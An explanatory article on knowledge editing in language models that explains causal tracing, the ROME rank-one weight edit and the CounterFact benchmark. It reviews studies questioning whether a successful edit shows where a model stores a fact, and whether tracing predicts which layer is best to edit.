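# Knowledge Editing as Engineering or as Evidence About Model Internals

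## Knowledge editing, causal tracing and ROME

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact while leaving its other behavior unchanged. Language models learn many facts during training, some of which are wrong or soon become outdated, and retraining a large model costs too much to be a routine way of correcting them. An editing method instead computes a small change to the model's weights so that, for example, a prompt about a building's location gets a new answer.

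People edit models for two reasons. The first is to correct a model efficiently and reliably, in which case they judge a method by its scores on test prompts (editing as a task). The second is to learn how the model works inside (editing as evidence). If changing the weights at one place in the network changes a fact, then perhaps the network stores the fact there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) pursued both aims in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a procedure called causal tracing to argue that facts are stored in particular layers, and they built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), that changes the weights in one of those layers, partly to test the argument. A year later, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit, although ROME edits facts well.

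### Facts and transformer layers

The editing literature writes a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, location, Seattle). To test whether a model has the fact, a researcher turns the subject and relation into a prompt and checks the probability that the model gives to the object as the next word. Triples have a direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate ROME edits.

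A transformer, the network design behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", for example, so the last token of the subject's name is "le". Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and this vector passes through a stack of layers; GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in most of the ROME experiments, has 48. Every layer adds two terms to the running state $h$ of token $i$:

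$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The attention term $a$ brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The term $m$ comes from the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer; some papers write FFN), which works on one token at a time and has two weight matrices:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

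Here $\gamma$ is a normalization and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The last token's state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next word.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a sentence that begins with "The Space Needle", the state at the final subject token, "le", is the same whether the sentence goes on to ask about the city, the height or the architect. Anything the model adds to that state has to work for every later question about the building, and the same constraint applies to the ROME edit.

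### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding which of a model's internal states matter for a given answer. It is a type of causal mediation analysis, and some papers call it by that broader name. The procedure runs the model three times on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run the experimenter passes the prompt through the model, records every state, and notes the probability of "Seattle", $P[o]$.

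In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the model still receives the question but loses most of the information about which building it concerns. The probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_*[o]$.

The last run repeats the corrupted one with a single exception. At one token and one layer, the experimenter overwrites the damaged state with the value from the clean run and lets all later computation proceed from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that one state was enough to carry much of the missing information. The total effect (TE) measures the damage, and the indirect effect (IE) measures how much of it one state repairs:

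$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\quad \text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Hase and colleagues report a trace for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the run with noise, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.5, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.499. For their statistics, Hase and colleagues divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that is restored. In this hypothetical example, it would be 0.54. This share can be compared between facts the model is nearly certain of and facts to which it gives only a modest probability.

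Repeating the last run for every token and every layer yields a grid of effects for one fact. Meng and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted one, and they report an average total effect of 18.6%. Two regions of the grid stood out. One lies in the final layers at the last token of the prompt, which is no surprise, since the answer comes out there. The other was new: at the last token of the subject, restoring the single state at layer 15 had an average indirect effect of 8.7%, a little under half of the total. (An appendix puts the restored probability at 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. The two figures do not agree, but either is a large part of the total.)

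To find out which part of the layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6% and the attention effect at 1.6%. These figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible effect. They took this as a sign that the information accumulates from layer to layer. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that patching (overwriting internal states in this way) several layers together may produce effects that no single layer has and so inflate the peaks in such plots. It recommends trying single layers first.

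The same work raises the concern that the noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise, including noise matched to the actual distribution of embeddings, and found total effects that were smaller but still large enough for tracing. Noise with much lower variance left too small a gap between the clean and corrupted runs to measure anything.

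Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLP layers more directly in a further experiment. They restored a clean state at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that the restored information could not pass through them. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of it, as one would expect if earlier MLP layers had already contributed to those higher states. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

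### The localization claim

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues claimed that factual associations are stored in the middle MLP layers and that the model recalls them while processing the last token of the subject's name. In their proposed mechanism, each middle MLP layer takes an input that encodes the subject and adds remembered properties of that subject to the running state. Attention in later layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it. Because other researchers' experiments had suggested that the order of transformer layers matters little, they also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact.

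The claim holds on average, and the paper includes exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is the first word, "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric", "Electric" contributes little to recalling the headquarters. The term "middle" is also loose, since the peak in GPT-2 XL is at layer 15 of 48, and some later authors call the same region early.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, including newer ones. The GPT and LLaMA families mostly fitted the original pattern. In the Qwen family, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, in several cases larger than restoring MLP outputs. However, when they severed the layer with the most concentrated effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the average indirect effect dropped by 84% for the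 MLP layer and by only 8% for the attention layer. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer. A harsher test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, again pointed to early attention in most Qwen models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), using a related patching technique, reports the same two sites as ROME in every language model it tested, but with attention active alongside the MLP layers at the early site. Together, these results support an early site around the subject, but not an exclusive role for the MLP layers in every model.

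Causal tracing restores activations, the temporary values that the model computes for one prompt. It does not directly show that a fact is stored in the weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. Meng and colleagues recognized this difference and turned to editing for evidence about the weights.

### The ROME edit

The idea that MLP layers act as memories came from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which observed that the equations of a feed-forward layer nearly match those of a key-value memory, which compares an input with stored keys and returns a mix of the corresponding values. In that account, each hidden unit is one memory cell. ROME takes a more distributed view, treating the layer's second weight matrix, $W_{proj}$ (from here on $W$), as a linear associative memory, a matrix for which $Wk \approx v$ holds for many pairs of a key vector $k$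 and a value vector $v$ at once. The key encodes a subject, and the value encodes what the model has learned about it.

Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME edits the MLP at layer 18, near the center of the MLP peak in the causal traces. The edit takes three steps.

ROME first computes the key $k_*$ by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and recording the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token. This vector varies with the preceding words, so ROME puts different random text before the name each time and averages the vectors.

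No existing text supplies the value $v_*$, so ROME next finds it by optimization. With the model's weights held fixed, ROME substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the output of the MLP layer at the last subject token and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. Because the new value replaces everything the layer used to contribute about the Space Needle, a second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a". This term is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which the model loses track of what kind of thing the subject is. In one of their examples, after a different method edited the model to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus.

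The last step changes $W$ so that the new key returns the new value. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes $\lVert \hat W K - V \rVert$, the error on the old pairs, subject to the exact constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ at the least-squares optimum for the old pairs, so that $WKK^T = VK^T$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^T$ leaves

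$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value required for the edit and the value the old matrix returns. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. Nobody can list the keys that training stored in the memory, but the formula uses them only through $C$, which ROME estimates up to a constant factor from 100,000 key vectors that the model produces on Wikipedia text. An edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

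A small case shows the formula at work. Set $C$ to the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the old keys spread evenly in all directions, and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old matrix returns $Wk_* = (2, 1)$, so the difference is $(-2, 2)$. Dividing by $k_*^Tk_* = 2$ gives $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$, and

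$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new key now returns the new value, $\hat W(1,1) = (0,3)$. The key $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $k_*$, returns $(2,-1)$ both before and after the edit. But the output for $(1,0)$ changes from $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$ because this key overlaps with $k_*$. In a language model, this kind of spillover would change an answer about some other subject with a similar key.

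The matrix $C$ limits the spillover where it would do the most damage. If the old keys lie mainly along the first axis, say with $C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, the same edit still sends $k_*$ to $(0,3)$, but the output for $(1,0)$ moves only to $(1.8, 0.2)$. In exchange, the edit changes the outputs more for keys along the second axis, where few old keys lie.

### Scoring an edit

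The algebra guarantees only that the edited matrix returns the right vector for one key. To check whether the model behaves sensibly after an edit, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that has since become a standard test. Each record specifies a false fact to insert, one that is unlikely to have appeared in the training data and that the model initially gives a low probability. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about other subjects whose true answer is also Ankara. The three basic measures of an edit are based on the model's responses to the original prompt, the paraphrases and the prompts about other subjects.

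| Measure | Example prompt | The edit passes if | GPT-2 XL before editing | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| Generalization | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara | 24.7% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in" | Ankara is more probable than Glasgow | 78.1% | 75.4% |

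Each percentage is the share of prompts that pass across 7,500 test records, with each record edited separately. The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, which a single low value pulls down sharply. ROME scores 89.2. Ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer, with no limit on the size of the change, also reaches 100.0% efficacy and 87.9% generalization, but its specificity falls to 40.4% because the edited model tends to give the new answer for neighboring subjects too. CounterFact also includes prompts for longer passages, which Meng and colleagues use to measure how repetitive the model's text has become and how well it fits the new fact.

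These tests are lenient in some respects. Efficacy on CounterFact compares only two candidate answers, so an edit passes if Glasgow has a probability of 3% and Ankara 2%, even if the model would produce a different word. zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark that Meng and colleagues also used, requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. The CounterFact paraphrases vary the wording of the relation but always keep the subject's name the same. A score for "edit success" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which metric was used.

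ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues presented it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and did not claim it was practical at scale. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended it to thousands of simultaneous edits with its successor, MEMIT, which divides each change among several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). MEMIT also replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares fit to all the new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two objectives and the reason MEMIT can insert a whole batch with one formula.

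## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly as a research instrument, so its editing scores also served as evidence for their claim about where the model stores facts. They wrote that inserting a new fact with both generalization and specificity "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms".

### The argument from edit to location

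The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal tracing picks out a place in the model: the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject.
2. An edit to the weights at that place makes the model give a new answer.
3. The new answer also appears for paraphrases of the prompt, while answers about other subjects stay the same.
4. Therefore the model stored the original fact at that place.

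In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe a template that much research on the inner workings of models follows. A researcher uses a heuristic to find a candidate location, edits the model there, and, if the behavior changes as expected, takes that as support for the heuristic's answer. Wang and Veitch count the ROME paper as an example.

Tests on paraphrases and other subjects matter because an edit that changes the answer to one exact sentence might only have taught the model to repeat a string. If the edit passes these wider tests, the new association behaves more like a fact, but this doesn't show where the old fact was stored. For example, if a ROME edit at layer 18 makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, then layer 18 can hold a link between the Space Needle and Paris that the rest of the model can use. The edit doesn't show whether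 the link to Seattle was ever in that layer.

The ROME formula also does not depend on whether the chosen layer stored the original fact. Suppose the matrix $W$ at that layer returned nothing for the subject, so that $Wk_* = 0$. The update would still produce a matrix with $\hat W k_* = v_*$, because the formula works for any $W$. Nor does the search for $v_*$ depend on where "Seattle" came from, since it looks for a vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", whatever the other layers contribute.

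Meng and colleagues make both a weaker and a stronger claim. In their introduction they conclude that mid-layer MLP modules "can store factual associations", which a successful edit supports directly. Later they write that they ran further edits to confirm that such associations "are indeed stored in the MLP modules" that tracing had identified. The stronger claim is harder to infer from the weaker one because they also conjecture that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If a new fact can be written equally well to every middle layer, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show which layer held the old one.

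### The sweep over layers and tokens

Comparing edits at different places in a model gives better evidence of where a fact is stored than one successful edit does. Meng and colleagues applied the ROME edit in GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token, computing the key from the chosen token each time. The edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens did poorly on generalization, specificity or both. Meng and colleagues observed that these results correlated strongly with the causal traces, and took the results as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

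The sweep is some evidence for the localization claim, which would have been weakened if ROME edits had worked best in the final layers or at the last token of the prompt. But the result has another possible explanation, based on what the model has computed by each point. At the token "Space", the model's state is the same for the Space Needle as for the Space Shuttle, so an edit there would affect both. At a token after the subject, the state depends on how the sentence continues, so an edit there may miss a paraphrase. In the lowest layers, the state at the last subject token does not yet include information from the rest of the name. In the highest layers, attention has already copied information away from that token, so a new value arrives too late to be useful. All of this would favor editing the middle layers at the last subject token, even in a model that stored the old fact somewhere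 else.

The same paper contains layer sweeps for fine-tuning that gave a different result. To make ordinary fine-tuning a fair baseline, Meng and colleagues used 50 CounterFact records to find the layer where it worked best. Fine-tuning here adjusts the same MLP matrix that ROME edits, but by gradient descent. They chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of 28 in GPT-J. With a cap on how far any weight could move, they chose layer 0 in both models. If the best layer for an edit were the layer that stores the fact, GPT-2 XL's facts would be in layer 18 judging by ROME and in layer 0 or 1 judging by fine-tuning. It is reasonable to give more weight to the ROME result because ROME is the better editor, with an overall score of 89.2 against 65.1 for unrestricted fine-tuning, but the inferred location then depends on which editing method is best at the time.

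Meng and colleagues also compared ROME with an edit to attention weights at layer 33, the center of the attention effect in their traces. Both edits made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome on the original prompt. When asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with edited attention still called it a symbol of France, while the model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their view that MLP layers recall facts and attention only passes them on. However, they edited attention with a different method, fine-tuning with a cap on the weight changes. The same kind of fine-tuning generalizes poorly in MLP layers too, where it passed only 48.7% of paraphrase tests in GPT-2 XL. The weak result for attention may therefore come from the method rather than the location.

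### Three questions behind "localization"

Some of the confusion comes from the word itself, which people use for three different questions.

| Question | How to test it | What the ROME paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model carry the information during a run? | Restore or damage activations | The strongest average effect before the end of the prompt is at the last subject token, layer 15 |
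| Which weights store the fact? | Damage weights and check whether the model loses the fact | An inference from tracing and editing |
| Where does an intervention work best? | Try edits at many places | ROME generalizes best at the last subject token, layer 18 |

The place where an edit works may or may not be where the fact is stored. The state at layer 15 contains everything that the layers below have added, so restoring it can bring back "Seattle" even if the weights that supplied the answer are in layer 5. Similarly, an edit may work well at a certain point because all the relevant information passes through it, or because nothing important interferes with the change there.

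Wang and Veitch call a successful edit tautological evidence for localization in the sense that an edit at that place can change the model's behavior. Concluding that the fact is stored there requires a further assumption, that an edit works well only where the model already keeps the information. Wang and Veitch tested this assumption.

### The best possible edit at random places

Wang and Veitch chose a case in which the evidence from editing looked strong. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), makes a model's answers more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and produce separate output vectors. The experiment used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, each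 with several true and several false answers.

To choose which heads ITI will modify, the researchers train a probe for each head, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the model has just read a true or a false answer. They keep the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate. For each of these, they subtract the head's average output on false answers from its average output on true ones, which gives a vector pointing from "false" to "true". While the model writes an answer, they add a multiple of this vector to the head's output at every step. Judge models then rate the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score is the product of the two ratings, so a model cannot score well by avoiding every question.

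Wang and Veitch repeated this procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The heads picked by probing scored much higher, with a p-value of $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, and the random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have concluded from this result alone that the model encodes truthfulness in the chosen heads.

But the comparison was biased against the random heads, because ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. If a head responds similarly to true and false answers, its probe is inaccurate, and the difference between its average activations for the two is mostly noise. Adding noise to a head does little for truthfulness. A random head could therefore fail because ITI computed a bad vector for it, even if a better vector at the same head would have worked.

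To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows. They paired true answers $y^+$ with false answers $y^-$ to the same question $x$ and trained the edit with an objective called identity preference optimization (IPO). Writing $\pi_0$ for the probabilities of the original model and $\pi_\phi$ for those of the edited one, the training moves the quantity

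$$\log \frac{\pi_\phi(y^+ \mid x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\phi(y^- \mid x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

toward a fixed positive target. The quantity is zero before training and grows as the edit makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one. The fixed target discourages changes larger than the task needs.

They also had to confine the edit to particular heads. Let $o$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer joined into one vector, and let $W_j$ be the matrix that carries the output of head $j$ into the model's running state. The trained edit adds the term

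$$\langle a, o \rangle \sum_j W_j b_j$$

to that state. Here $b_j$ is the vector inserted at head $j$, as in ITI, and the product $\langle a, o\rangle$ sets its strength for the current input. Setting $b_j$ to zero for every head outside the chosen set keeps the edit inside the set. For a ceiling, Wang and Veitch trained rank-one changes to the attention output matrices with no restriction on heads, which they treat as tuning the full model.

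Wang and Veitch found that optimized edits to the 16 heads picked by probing came close to this ceiling. However, optimized edits to the random sets, which had failed under ITI, were often just as effective. Without that comparison, the result for the probed heads would have looked like the best possible support for the claim that they encode truthfulness.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behavior, so they next optimized a separate edit for each of 24 individual heads chosen at random. Five of these edits worked as well as tuning the full model, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. If that share held for all 1,024 heads, about 200 would work that well, though 24 is a small sample. It makes little sense to say that truthfulness is stored in one head when editing many others works equally well.

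The single-head edits are somewhat less local than they sound. Only $b$, which determines where the edit writes, is restricted to one head. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, the vector $a$ still reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer to set the edit's strength. This probably makes it easier for a single-head edit to succeed, but it doesn't support the claim that one location is special, since the edit could write through many different heads.

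The one exception was a multiple-choice score, which compares the probabilities of fixed candidate answers. On this score, the heads picked by probing kept a slight advantage even with optimized edits. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for how the model ranks given answers, though not for the text it generates, and they caution that the result is not rigorous evidence even for that. This matters for knowledge editing because efficacy on CounterFact also compares the probabilities of two fixed answers.

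The experiment shows that a controlled comparison can favor the chosen place in a model by a wide margin and still be misleading, because the editing recipe suits that place better. This result applies to ROME only in part. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, which a model may express through many components, whereas the location of the Space Needle is a single fact. The experiment concerned attention heads in one model and used 6,560 training pairs, while ROME changes an MLP layer for one fact at a time. The experiment also does not show that a fact edit would work equally well in any MLP layer, and ROME's own sweep found large differences between places.

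### How an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this could happen in MLP layers. They studied activation patching along a single direction, which replaces an activation vector's component in that direction with its value from another prompt and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

Suppose an MLP layer has only two hidden units, and the layer's output matrix uses only the second. The activations are $(1, 0)$ for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and $(-1, 0)$ for "The Colosseum is in". A positive value in the second unit would push the model toward "Paris", but that unit is 0 for both prompts. The layer therefore does not help the model tell the two landmarks apart, because the only unit that differs has no effect on the output.

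We now patch the Colosseum prompt along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have components $1/\sqrt 2$ and $-1/\sqrt 2$ along $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt 2\, v = (1, 1)$ and turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$. This activates the second unit, and the model's output shifts toward "Paris". The patch works by combining a difference that the model never uses with a normally inactive pathway, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant. Its success could be mistaken for evidence that the layer encodes the landmark's location along $v$.

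In a real model, Makelov and colleagues found a direction along which patching changes the output by activating a dormant pathway. The model's task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and the direction lay in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to that task. They then extended the argument to facts by showing that a patch along one direction implies an approximately equivalent rank-one change to the weights. An edit of ROME's type can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited matrix stored the fact. They offer this as an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that editing can work well in layers where tracing shows little effect.

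Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but implausible that the direction is real and the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out, because their analysis suggests that such directions exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model. If they are right, the middle layers may be interchangeable, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, but for a different reason than Meng and colleagues had in mind, which is that the layers are interchangeable as places to write. Patching can still be useful. In the same task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the running state that does seem to carry the relevant information, but they knew from an earlier analysis where to look, and they confirmed the direction with further tests of how the model uses it.

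### Facts, grammar and token patterns

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) directly examined edits to facts. They tested ROME and a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2022. That method attributes a fact to two to five MLP neurons, called knowledge neurons, and edits the fact by changing their activations.

Niu and colleagues applied this method to rules of grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, an older language model, the method located grammatical number in two neurons. It identified one neuron for 93% of the tested pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that", and the other for all pairs with "these" or "those". By Niu and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as localized as facts, and in the same upper layers.

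Switching off these neurons had a measurable but small effect. With the plural neuron off, plural words such as "these" became less likely, but the model's preferred answer changed in at most 5.2% of cases. The probability of "scattered" also fell. That word can modify a singular noun (as in "scattered rioting") but usually accompanies a plural one, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together. For factual edits, Niu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

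In tests by Niu and colleagues, ROME edits changed the target answer in 96% to 100% of cases, but scores were much lower on closely related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling Ottawa the capital. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in how words follow one another, which they do not consider knowledge.

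Some of these failures are expected from ROME's design. Meng and colleagues had already said that each edit works in only one direction, and ROME computes its key from the subject's name, so a different name for the same thing may produce a different key. All of these results are compatible with the localization claim if the model stores many separate associations, each tied to particular words. But then a successful edit locates at most one of these associations, and the claim is no longer about where the model stores the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The grammar results are also compatible with storage in MLP layers, which could hold grammatical patterns as well as facts, but they remove a reason for thinking that the methods had found something specific to factual knowledge.

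### Controls for using an edit as evidence

Some recent papers still use editing results to infer where facts are stored. *HiEdit* (2026) presents a method that chooses which layers to change for each edit. In Llama-3-8B, the method selected certain layers, such as layer 13, for more than 88% of the edits, which the paper interprets as a sign of their "central role in knowledge representation". *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that editing a layer chosen by an algorithm worked better than editing a fixed layer, and that editing the chosen layer together with its neighbors worked best. It concludes that knowledge is distributed across layers. But editing several layers allows more weights to be changed than editing one, which could improve the results wherever the fact was stored.

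Comparing the chosen place with random places of the same size would address that problem. In the second case, this means also editing random groups of neighboring layers. *HiEdit* does test random layers, and the layers it chose scored better, especially on specificity. One version of the test introduced random layers only after training the network that computes the weight changes, which may handicap those layers much as ITI handicapped random heads. A fairer version used random layers during training too. Both versions show that the choice of layers affects the scores, but editing a layer can work well even if the model stored the fact elsewhere.

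Each location also needs the best edit possible there, within the same limits on how many weights change and by how much. Using the same method and settings everywhere is not enough. Wang and Veitch, for example, used a learning rate 20 times higher for single heads than for all heads together, because smaller sets of heads benefited from a higher rate.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer. They then compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer reached 98.7% accuracy on the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL, against 100% for the best layer per fact, and the difference was smaller in the two other models. The gap was wider on a dataset of biographies, at 82.6% against 89.0% in GPT-2 XL.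 Because one layer works for nearly every fact, its success is better evidence about the model and the editing method than about where any particular fact is stored. These edits also all used one method, and another might work best at a different layer, as fine-tuning did in GPT-2 XL.

Neither control tests whether the location is necessary for the model to produce the original fact. Wang and Veitch describe the strictest standard for localization as showing that a location is unique, or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few attention heads would require this standard, because otherwise the behavior could change through unmonitored heads. The test for a fact is to disable the weights in question and check whether the model loses the fact in every phrasing but keeps it after equal damage elsewhere.

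Redundancy makes such tests hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier work in which later parts of a model compensated when researchers disabled a component, so a fact that survives the damage may still have depended on the damaged place in normal use. If information builds up over many MLP layers, as Meng and colleagues propose, no single layer may be necessary, and researchers have to disable a whole range of layers and compare the result with disabling an equally large range elsewhere. An ordinary ROME edit cannot replace this test because it swaps the layer's old output for the subject with a new one in a single step, so the switch from "Seattle" to "Paris" does not show whether losing the old output mattered. Researchers could isolate the effect of that loss by replacing the old output with a neutral value and checking whether "Seattle" disappears.

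## Whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work

If causal tracing identifies the layers that store a fact, editing those layers should be the best way to change it. Meng and colleagues found that tracing results and editing scores match when averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether the match holds for individual facts, which matters to someone who traces a fact to decide where to edit it.

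Their own traces gave them reason to doubt that tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and noted the layer at which each trace peaked. In their numbering, which starts at 1, ROME edits layer 6 and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9. Both methods edit facts reliably, yet many traces peaked in other layers, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The exact distribution of peaks depends on how many layers the experimenter restores together, because restoring smaller groups shifts the peaks toward the two ends of the model.

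### The test on individual facts

The 652 facts came from about a tenth of CounterFact. Hase and colleagues kept a fact if the true answer appeared in the first 36 tokens that GPT-J wrote after the prompt, which happened for 32.6% of the prompts. They then applied ROME to each fact at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28).

Their main measure of edit success is the rewrite score. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, then

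$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

One record changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. If the edit raised the probability of "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.90, the rewrite score would be 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90. This score is stricter than efficacy on CounterFact, where the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one.

To measure the tracing effect at a layer, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers centered on it and took the largest effect at any token. Each fact thus had a tracing effect and a rewrite score at every layer.

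At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was -0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were slightly harder to edit there. The minus sign deserves little weight, because the correlation was near zero at most layers and was -0.006 when Hase and colleagues repeated the layer 6 analysis with unscaled measures like those in the ROME paper.

They also fitted regressions that predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

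| Predictor of ROME's rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The combined regression gives each layer its own slope, so tracing could have mattered at some layers and not at others. Even so, tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

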